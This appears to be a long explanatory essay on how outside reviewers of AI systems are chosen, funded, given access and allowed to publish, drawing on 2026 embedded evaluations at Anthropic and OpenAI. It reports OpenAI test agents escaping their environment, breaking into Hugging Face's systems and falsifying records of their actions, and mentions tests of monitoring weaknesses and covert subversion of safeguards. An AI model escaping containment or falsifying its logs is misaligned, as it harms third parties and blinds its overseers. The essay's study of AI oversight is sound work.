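If the health service draws its panel at random from its patients, each member has a 0.95 chance of coming from outside the community. A panel of eight therefore has a 0.66 chance (0.95⁸) of including no one from the community. That chance is still 0.36 with twenty members, and it takes 59 members to bring it below 0.05. If there is a second community of the same size, a random panel of eight would include someone from both only about one time in ten, and a panel of twenty about four times in ten.

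These figures assume that anyone from the community would spot the problem and mention it. If only half of them would, a panel of eight misses it with probability 0.82 and a panel of twenty with probability 0.60. Reserving two seats for people from the community would reduce the probability of a miss to 0.25, as long as the two members' chances of spotting and mentioning the problem are independent. A random panel would need 55 members to do as well.

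The service should therefore choose most reviewers for the expertise it needs. It could reserve one seat for a person who has worked with distressed speakers of each language, one for a clinician who has treated suicidal patients, and one for someone who can check the statistics.

Reserved seats work only for gaps that somebody has already noticed. Nobody would reserve a seat for people who share phones unless they knew that shared phones were a problem. A couple of randomly chosen patients would be useful because they might notice gaps that others had missed.

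### Who appoints members, and who can remove them

*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out the choices for a company that wants a standing board to reduce the risks of its AI, including what expertise and backgrounds the members should have, how many there should be, and how they should join and leave. The company's directors could appoint the first members themselves or set up a committee to do it. The company or the board could choose later members. Members could leave at the end of a fixed term, by resigning, or by being removed.

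How later board members are chosen may matter more than it first seems. A company could appoint an independent board, then replace the members who criticize the company as their terms expire. Letting the board pick its own successors would prevent this, but members may choose people who think as they do. A single long term with no reappointment would at least mean that members don't need to please anyone to keep their seats.

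Even reviewers who are chosen and paid independently can lose their independence if the company they review has the power to remove them. In Gujarat, plants in the new system couldn't dismiss an auditor to get a better report. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what people may post on the company's platforms, has a similar protection. Members serve three-year terms, and Meta funds the board through a trust. The trustees may remove members for breaking the code of conduct but not for their decisions.

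Google's external advisory council shows how badly the first appointments can go. On 26 March 2019, Google announced a council of eight outsiders, all chosen by the company, who were to meet four times that year to consider subjects such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organisation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, gave up his seat. Google closed the council on 4 April, before it had ever met.

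Google had some reason to want a conservative member, since many of its users are conservatives. The employees also had a reasonable complaint, because Google had given a seat to someone who opposed legal protections that transgender people wanted, and transgender people would have to live with systems the council had discussed. Publishing a list of candidates and inviting objections would not have settled this disagreement, but Google would have learned of it before appointing anyone. It could then have explained its choice or added members with other views.

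A company is only one possible appointer:

| Who appoints | Advantage | Danger | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | It can act quickly and knows its own systems | It may choose agreeable people | Public nominations and fixed terms |
| A regulator | The company can't shop for a lenient reviewer | Officials may lack expertise or face political pressure | Published qualifications for reviewers |
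| Affected groups | Members know about harms that others miss | Leaders may speak over their own members | Nominations from several groups in each community |
| A lottery | Nobody can pack the panel | Small groups and rare skills may get no seat | Some seats reserved for specific knowledge |

Choosing reviewers by lottery from all patients brings ordinary experience into the review, while choosing them by lottery from a list of qualified reviewers stops the company from picking its own examiner. The experiment in Gujarat supports only the second method.

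For the interview assistant, a combination of selection methods seems best. A health regulator could draw two technical reviewers from a list of qualified people, patients' and community groups could nominate one person for each of the six languages, and a lottery among patients could fill two more seats. All ten should receive the same daily rate whatever they conclude. Unpaid seats would mostly go to people with money or spare time, and patients who lose a day's wages to attend are unlikely to return. Many regulators don't have the staff to run this process, and it would be excessive for a small change to the assistant.

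### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

In the AI industry, developers mostly choose their own external reviewers. In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner for embedded assessment, in which external evaluators get access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes red-teaming models and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work.

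The two companies already had close business ties. They expanded their partnership in December 2025, when Anthropic announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a part of Accenture dedicated to helping clients use Claude. Accenture planned to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude and give tens of thousands of its developers Anthropic's coding tool. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called this Anthropic's largest deployment so far. The companies were also developing joint products for banks, hospitals and governments. An earlier collaboration, which included Amazon's cloud business, included plans to train more than 1,400 Accenture engineers on Anthropic's models.

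Accenture is a large customer of the company it will evaluate, and it earns money when other customers adopt Claude. A damning report could cost it more in lost consulting work than it earns from the evaluation. Faculty isn't well separated from the rest of the firm either. Its founder, Marc Warner, is now Accenture's chief technology officer, according to HFS Research's *Stress-test Accenture’s end-to-end AI story before it lands on your shortlist*.

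Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the December agreement, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). The OpenAI partnership makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but it also gives Accenture a broader interest in companies feeling comfortable adopting AI, and evaluating several developers would not remove that interest.

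On the day Anthropic announced that it had chosen Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that assess AI. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the letter's minimum conditions for embedded evaluators are that frontier AI companies do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and do not make any payment depend on what they find. Anthropic doesn't own Accenture, but it would be hard to argue that the two companies have no other significant business together.

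Anthropic chose Accenture because it helps businesses and governments put AI to use and understands how they use it in practice. This experience matters because a model that performs well in tests can still fail because of how people use it. A consultant who has installed assistants in hospitals might think to ask how night nurses use them before a specialist in language models would. Accenture also has far more staff than any non-profit evaluator. But its practical experience comes from the same work that creates its conflict of interest. Anthropic could use Accenture's staff to design and run tests, and ask an organisation that doesn't do such work to choose the questions and judge the results.

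Anthropic also says that the work is important and urgent enough to justify funding Accenture directly for now, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out how odd it is for a company to pay its evaluator while saying that evaluators should not be funded this way. The position is at least coherent, because nobody has set up a pool yet and waiting for one would delay the review. It would be more convincing if Anthropic published an end date for the direct payments.

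ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that Anthropic expects developers to work with several evaluators at once. In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers access close to that of its own employees. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes METR as the only evaluator so far in the highest of three tiers. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* says that evaluators must have suitable expertise and be independent of the developer, for example by holding no shares in the developer and taking no funding from it. If that rule covers all three tiers, Accenture can't meet it while Anthropic pays for its work.

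A company that hires five evaluators can still give the most important questions to the friendliest one. It would help if someone outside the company decided which evaluator examines what.

### Money and people

METR avoids the problem of direct payment by relying on donations. It has roughly $71 million in funding commitments and says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, although critics have questioned its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Earlier, in October 2024, the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic funders, committed about $38 million to METR and the research organisation RAND. RAND (2024) said the money would pay for better evaluation methods and for testing each new generation of the most advanced systems before deployment.

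Donors have interests too, and those interests influence which risks reviewers examine. In that project, RAND was to contribute its expertise on misuse and METR its expertise on AI systems that act by themselves. Those are sensible priorities for people worried about catastrophe, but funding for them would not cover a review of why speakers of one language keep abandoning a mental-health interview. The health service would probably have to pay for that review itself or persuade the government to.

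Tech Policy Press calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and has published a proposal for the leading AI companies to pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an association those companies founded, would convene them and provide the initial money. The fund would break the direct link between a developer and its evaluator. But if the companies controlled the fund together, an evaluator who embarrassed one of them might worry about how the others would react. And if each company could still pick its evaluator, the fund would change only how evaluators are paid, while Gujarat also changed how they were chosen. An independent board could decide who gets the money, set the fees in advance and assign the work.

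Government funding would make evaluators independent of the industry but expose them to political pressure. A minister who wants to attract AI companies might cut their budget after an unwelcome report. A compulsory levy on developers, with the rate fixed for several years, would make it harder for either a company or a minister to threaten the evaluators' funding.

*AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (CNBC, 2026) describes the evaluators as a handful of small groups, mostly non-profits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem is partly money and that evaluation needs a viable business model.

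More money may not help quickly, though. The $2 billion that Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest comes to $400 million a year, which would buy more than 600 limited audits at the highest price Brundage and colleagues estimate for one, but there are nowhere near enough teams to do them. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised. AI companies want many of the same people and can usually pay them more.

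Strict rules on independence would make this shortage worse. A ban on anyone who has worked for a developer would exclude many people who know how these companies operate, including METR's founder, Beth Barnes, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind. A ban on current business ties would exclude far fewer people and address a more direct conflict of interest. Evaluators could also train specialists from other fields, such as clinicians and accident investigators, who already know how to question a confident organisation.

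### The European Code and its exceptions

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is meant to allow for the shortage. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test their most capable models for severe risks, in addition to running their own tests. To qualify, evaluators need substantial expertise in the risk they are examining, and skill and experience in testing models. They must also have suitable information security and agree to protect confidential business information.

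A developer doesn't need outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, another model that has already been through the required assessment. The second is when it looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for example through a public call, and failed to appoint any. In that case, it must take account of the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

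An exception for a failed search is understandable because there are so few evaluators that a small developer might otherwise have to wait indefinitely. But the developer runs the search and can make it more likely to fail by offering a low fee or a tight schedule. The requirement to allow for extra uncertainty is a weak substitute for review, because the developer decides how much difference the uncertainty makes. The European Commission's AI Office could narrow the exception by keeping a public list of qualified evaluators and when they are available. A developer would then struggle to claim that it had found nobody when evaluators on the list were available.

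## How much should outside reviewers be able to see and publish?

A public list of evaluators would help a developer find one, but the developer would still control what the evaluator could see. It might offer a login to the finished product, or a desk and a staff laptop. It would also negotiate the contract over what the evaluator may publish. Even an independent expert can't judge a system she hasn't seen, and readers can't check her conclusions if the developer has redacted the evidence.

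### What each kind of access can show

Anyone can test a public product. Suppose a journalist poses as a patient, tells the invented health service's assistant that she wants to die, and never hears from a nurse. She has shown that the service can fail, but she doesn't know how often it fails or whether the fault lay with the model, the alert system or the night staff. The developer could also change the assistant the next day or close her account.

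Most outside evaluators of advanced models work through a test interface, which lets them send a model thousands of questions and record its answers, often before release. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies about safety, that outside testers of its o3 model had received early versions as well as the final candidates for release. Testing early versions gives the developer time to fix what the testers find, but only tests of the final version cover the model users will get. With enough questions, reviewers can estimate how often a model fails, but they can't easily show that it lacks a dangerous ability, because a better question might have revealed it.

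In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argued that testers who see only a model's answers miss too much. They wanted auditors to have white-box access too, meaning access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the values it computes while answering. With this access, an auditor can search for inputs that make the model fail instead of guessing, and can retrain a copy to find out whether a model that refuses a task is actually unable to do it. Casper and colleagues also asked for "outside-the-box" access to code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. They added that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had.

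A reviewer can find a weak argument by reading documents, without running any tests. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report using non-public material and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR was judging the argument, so the risk itself may still be low. But a reviewer who gets only documents sees only what somebody wrote down, and has to trust the company to have sent the right ones.

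Employees can fill some of the gaps. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, points out that staff know things no document records, and that reviewers can compare what staff say with the official account. But staff may censor themselves in front of a reviewer or move delicate discussions elsewhere.

A reviewer with access to live systems can test the safeguards actually in use, so she depends less on other people's accounts of them. A copy built for outsiders may differ from the original, and it would soon be out of date because developers change their internal systems so often. In the health service, for example, a reviewer with live access could set off an alert at three in the morning instead of only reading the night nurse's rota.

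### Time

Reviewers with generous access may still have too little time to use it. In April 2025, METR reported that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short period. According to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR expected the model would have scored higher with more "elicitation effort", meaning work on the prompts and tools that bring out a model's abilities. OpenAI rejected the suggestion that it was compromising on safety. Rushed tests tend to underestimate a model's abilities.

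A short visit limits how much a reviewer can verify about the interview assistant. If she needs five minutes to read an interview, she can read 480 in a 40-hour week. If she finds no missed alerts, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 1 in 160. Three weeks would lower it to 1 in 480. To check the developer's claim of fewer than 1 in 10,000, she would have to read for more than a year. She could use a program to mark the interviews, but then she would need time to check the program. If the developer picked the interviews, she would learn little about the rest even after a year of reading.

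### Two visits in 2026

Embedded assessment is meant to combine access to documents, staff and live systems. Charnock and colleagues identify METR's visit to Anthropic in March 2026 as the first at a leading AI developer. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the monitoring that Anthropic uses on its internal AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own). According to METR, the employee found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR described one as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a reviewer with only a test interface would probably have missed it.

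Anthropic acted quickly on some of the findings. But METR's public account doesn't mention any test of whether alarms reached someone in time to prevent harm.

The second visit came after agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate what the agents had done. The two organisations planned to spend two days on site but spent six, over three visits. According to Reuters, the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

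The investigators had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine. Reading the message board alone, at one entry a minute, would take one person about ten working years, so they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000 in computing credits. The investigators couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They estimated that the transcripts lacked about 10 per cent of the activity of the agents under investigation, and in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they reviewed, those agents had used techniques for falsifying the record of their actions.

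OpenAI also had the right to redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR and Redwood said they had changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but had lost nothing else important to their conclusions. They stood by the findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also admitted that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected their drafting and redaction decisions. A better contract would not fully solve this problem, because reviewers who depend on an invitation have a reason to be gentle even when they have full control over the text.

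METR and Redwood later returned to OpenAI for a narrower exercise. In October, METR reported that one employee from each organisation had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new weaknesses there too.

### From pledges to contracts

On 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators desks, company laptops and ongoing access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment staff. They would be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", although Anthropic could redact information that was sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to a third party. It could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised employee-like access, and his company said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

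According to two people whom Reuters didn't name, both companies were less generous in the negotiations that followed, and as late as 5 October were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals, and one of the two sources said the parties had discussed having employees watch the evaluators work. Another source said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

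Anthropic replied that this account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The sources are anonymous, but Anthropic's reply confirms part of their account. Reuters also saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

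Such clauses are normal in business. Rumman Chowdhury, head of Humane Intelligence, which helped run the Singapore tests, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up in return for privileged access, whether or not anyone says so.

On 15 October, Anthropic set out the terms of its three tiers of access. As Reuters reported, evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public. METR's tier, the highest, adds access roughly equal to an employee's. Even METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models.

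Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it can't veto METR's publications and can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

The lowest tier gives reviewers a reason to please the company they are reviewing. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards, and the review would help decide whether it did. Anthropic could reduce this pressure by publishing the criteria for moving up a tier.

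### OpenAI's agreements in November

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Mowshowitz (2026) collects many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, an issue of his AI newsletter. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether the safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR will choose its own priorities within the access OpenAI has agreed to, and METR and OpenAI have a preliminary agreement on another test of the monitoring.

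Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may be useful, but it is hard to count as independent review if the reports go mainly to the company under review.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any of the four agreements. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff will examine some of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and manipulation by its models. They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends. It pays for the computing but doesn't pay Transluce or its staff. OpenAI decides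 whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

| Review | Scope | People and duration | Contact with staff | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | Part of the monitoring of internal agents | One person, three weeks | On site | METR published its findings without some sensitive details |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | Agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident | Six days over three visits | On site; could ask how OpenAI had built the data | OpenAI could redact almost anything non-public; the report explains how redactions mattered |
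| METR at Anthropic, from October | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people; Anthropic has pledged ongoing access | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, with set exceptions | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | One review of that chapter | More limited than METR's | Anthropic must approve publication |
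| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly subvert safeguards | Six people, four months | Discussions with researchers, but limits on publishing what they say | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | Selected tests of model behaviour | Six weeks | On site, with a point of contact | Editorial control, but redaction of non-public information and no results on internal-only models |

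### What employees can tell a reviewer

Under an unusual term in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The term protects OpenAI from rumours and from employees who are wrong. But it also means that if an engineer reveals a problem that left no trace in the records, OpenAI decides whether the public hears about it.

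Employees also have to feel safe enough to talk. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three allege that the company used pretexts to punish them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He said he had never shared its intellectual property.

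OpenAI denies that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it says that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that an investigation found a breach of trust beyond what they described in their open letter. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

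Outsiders can't settle this from the public evidence because OpenAI hasn't said what the breach was. Balesni feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but the November agreement suggests that it didn't. The three also warned that their former colleagues would become more cautious. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, because engineers who don't know what they're allowed to share may tell reviewers nothing.

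A written rule on what staff may discuss, and with whom, would protect both the company and its employees. The day before Anthropic announced its tiers, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. These would help employees speak freely, but under a term like Apollo's, much of what they said might still go unpublished.

### METR's study of the pace at Anthropic

The clearest example of deep access combined with heavy redaction is a report METR published on 5 November. METR had spent about 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, its own estimates of their progress and interviews with researchers. METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report.

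The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a main estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models on an index combining many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused this acceleration, and it attributed most of it to AI.

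Employees who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would have been without AI. This figure comes from informal polls and interviews, so it deserves less weight than the test scores. It also measures individual productivity, which can rise much more than the productivity of the whole company.

The result depended on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from the public models alone, one could still argue that the pace hadn't changed apart from one jump. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". An outsider with only the public report could not have discovered this.

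Readers can't check much of the reasoning, however. Anthropic redacted several of the findings that had most influenced METR's view of the risk, including the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress. The public can therefore read that METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks, but not why. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary reposted by uncutnews.ch, describes terms under which Anthropic could redact any non-public information, while METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted information. METR concluded that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

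Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said that details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

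The roadmap argument is good, and Anthropic did let METR publish an unflattering finding about its risk report. But the same redactions also protected Anthropic as it prepared to sell shares to the public, and readers can't tell which reason applied to which passage. A second evaluator could read the full evidence and report whether it supported METR's conclusions, without publishing the details.

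McCandlish said the study was separate from Anthropic's new programme of embedded evaluators. The study's redaction terms were also much broader than the categories Anthropic announced in October, so the study does not test whether Anthropic will keep to those categories.

### The design choices

Charnock and colleagues list seven questions that a developer and an evaluator need to settle before an embedded assessment. They focus on AI that developers use internally, because judging its risks depends heavily on seeing live systems. But most of the questions apply to any review.

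| Question | Main options | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Monitoring of internal agents; limits on what agents can do; whether models behave as their developers intend | All three, at a minimum |
| How to gather evidence | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long to stay | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
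| When to review | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Where continuous review isn't yet possible, scheduled reviews with follow-up after serious events |
| What terms to set | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Agree on all four beforehand |
| What to publish | Nothing, a notice that the review happened, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
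| Where to take serious concerns | No set route, a senior employee, an oversight body, or government | A named senior employee, then the board or another oversight body |

A fixed period makes costs predictable, but the investigation at OpenAI shows how badly people can misjudge how much time they need. A flexible period can expand to fit what the reviewers find, though the two sides may disagree about when the reviewers have seen enough. Because findings go out of date so quickly, Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence. They point out that American regulators keep at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant. Evaluators who stay for years may grow close to their hosts, so the paper suggests having off-site colleagues check their findings.

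The access rule is the most useful of the recommendations. Developers would have to give evaluators any further information they asked for or tell them the specific reason for refusing. This puts the burden of justification on the developer, which makes sense because evaluators can't explain why they need a file they have never seen.

The paper also discusses exit clauses, which let a developer block the findings but not hide that a review took place. These might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but they would distort the published record. Suppose evaluators carry out 100 reviews and find a serious problem in 30, and developers block half of those 30 reports. The public would see 85 reports, and 15 of them, about 18 per cent, would describe a serious problem, when the true rate is 30 per cent. Listing every review would at least let readers count the 15 missing reports. Charnock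 and colleagues eventually want guarantees that developers can't block findings at all.

The paper bases all of this on very little experience, mainly one short pilot and one incident investigation. According to the paper, there is no known trial of the method on the security controls that contain AI agents. The claim that the benefits substantially outweigh the costs is a reasonable judgement, but nobody has measured either.

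### Which limits are reasonable?

Developers have some reason to fear for their trade secrets. An evaluator on site may overhear a conversation about an unrelated project or learn how engineers solve a problem, and then take a job with a competitor. Banking regulators face a similar risk, and some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. A similar waiting period before joining a rival developer would limit evaluators' careers without restricting their findings.

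Reuters' sources also described a plan to stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This seems fair for individuals, but if it applied to whole organisations, METR could not work at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and hardly anyone could compare the two.

Security is also a concern. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. This is partly an argument for having reviewers work inside the company, because a reviewer who uses a company laptop in a supervised room doesn't need to receive secret files over the internet. Charnock and colleagues see this as one of the main advantages of embedded assessment, and the European Central Bank's inspectors already work in locked offices at the banks they examine.

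Legal risk is harder to remove. A court once ordered the American bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on its security breach, and developers may reasonably worry that a frank review will end up as evidence against them. An evaluator can't promise to refuse a court order, but it can promise to warn the developer about one, where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep the material confidential.

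Customer data deserves the strongest protection because it contains other people's secrets. Patients who told the interview assistant about abuse or suicide didn't agree to let auditors read their words. But reviewers who read no real interviews can't tell whether the tests resembled them. The health service could ask patients for permission, then let reviewers come to its premises and read only the interviews of those who agreed. Patients who refuse may differ from those who agree, so the reviewers should report how many refused in each language.

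Some of OpenAI's limits go beyond these concerns. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, which OpenAI signed voluntarily, but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI answers that assessors get what each evaluation needs, including some of the same models, code, data and discussions that its researchers use. It presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, and Mowshowitz notes that it didn't mention Altman's pledge.

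Limiting each evaluator to what the work requires is reasonable, and even employees can't open every file. But the critics are right that OpenAI promised more. An employee who needs another document can usually ask a colleague, while Transluce has to ask the company it is assessing. The fewer refusals the published list contains, the stronger OpenAI's case against the critics will be. The two organisations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, after the pilot, but haven't settled the details.

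The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend. Developers may use their most capable models internally for months before releasing them, or never release them. If METR had worked under the same restriction at Anthropic, it could not have published the estimate that depended on unreleased models. OpenAI could let Transluce describe dangerous behaviour without naming the model or giving its scores, which would still protect OpenAI's product plans. The company's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings, but it is part of the board of OpenAI's own foundation.

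The health service is in a stronger position than any of these evaluators, because it is a customer and can put access into the contract before it pays. It could require the developer to let reviewers test the exact version that patients will use, read the assistant's instructions and speak to engineers without a manager present. The developer could keep the wording of the instructions out of the published report, but would have to allow the failure rate in each language to be included. If the developer refused these terms, the service could buy from someone else, which would be much harder once the assistant had started interviewing patients.

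## What happens when reviewers object?

Before it signs the contract, the health service also has to decide what will happen if the reviewers object. Suppose they find, a week before launch, that the assistant misses far more suicidal patients in one of the six languages than in the others. If they can only advise, the project manager can thank them and launch on time. If they can refuse, nobody uses the assistant until they are satisfied, and patients who speak the other five languages have to wait too. Reviewers can also have powers between these two:

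| Power | What the reviewers can do | What the organisation can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Recommend changes, or recommend against going ahead | Ignore them without anyone outside knowing |
| Require a written answer | Make the organisation accept each recommendation or give reasons for refusing | Give weak reasons |
| Publish dissent | Tell the public that they object, and why | Launch anyway and put up with the criticism |
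| Delay | Hold up the launch for a set time or until someone has done more tests | Launch the same system when the delay ends |
| Refuse | Stop the launch | Redesign the system, appeal, or replace the reviewers if the rules allow it |

A reviewer can have some of these powers without the others. Canada's peer reviewers get a written answer, for example, but their objections can't delay a launch. The city of Amsterdam continued with Smart Check after explaining its reasons to the welfare recipients' council.

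### Axon's ethics board

Axon, an American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board of outside experts. The board could advise the company and publish reports, and it changed several of Axon's decisions even though it had no power to block them. In 2019 it advised against face recognition on body cameras because the technology wasn't reliable enough to justify using it, and Axon agreed not to sell it. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) lists this among the board's successes, along with Axon's withdrawal of a tool for collecting data from social media and its support for laws on licence-plate readers.

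In 2022, Axon consulted its AI ethics board about a small trial of drones carrying Tasers. Police would use a drone only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. The board voted 8–4 against the trial. Members knew Axon might run it anyway, so they also set out the controls a responsible trial would need, and they began writing a public report.

On 2 June, shortly after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon announced a very different plan. It wanted to put Taser-equipped drones in schools and other public places, where AI-powered surveillance would activate them. Barry Friedman, the board's chair, told The Markup in *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that he had begged Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, not to go public without consulting the board, as its operating principles required. MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics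 board resign* (2022) reports Smith's defence that the idea belonged in the public conversation about school safety.

Nine members resigned on 6 June. They objected that constant surveillance would harm communities that police already watch too closely, that the drones had no realistic chance of solving the problem of mass shootings, and that Axon had failed to consult them.

Accounts of the episode often confuse the two proposals. The 8–4 vote was about the small trial, and the members' statement mentions no vote on the drones for schools. Axon therefore did consult the board about Taser drones, but bypassed it on the plan it announced. Accounts also disagree about the board's size. The Markup gives 12 members, while Henriquez (2022), in *Axon Ethics Board members resign*, gives 13. The statement has nine signatures and no total, but the vote implies at least 12 members, and a thirteenth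 may not have voted. The members also wrote that none of them expected the announcement and that they had pleaded with Axon beforehand, so they presumably learned of it very late.

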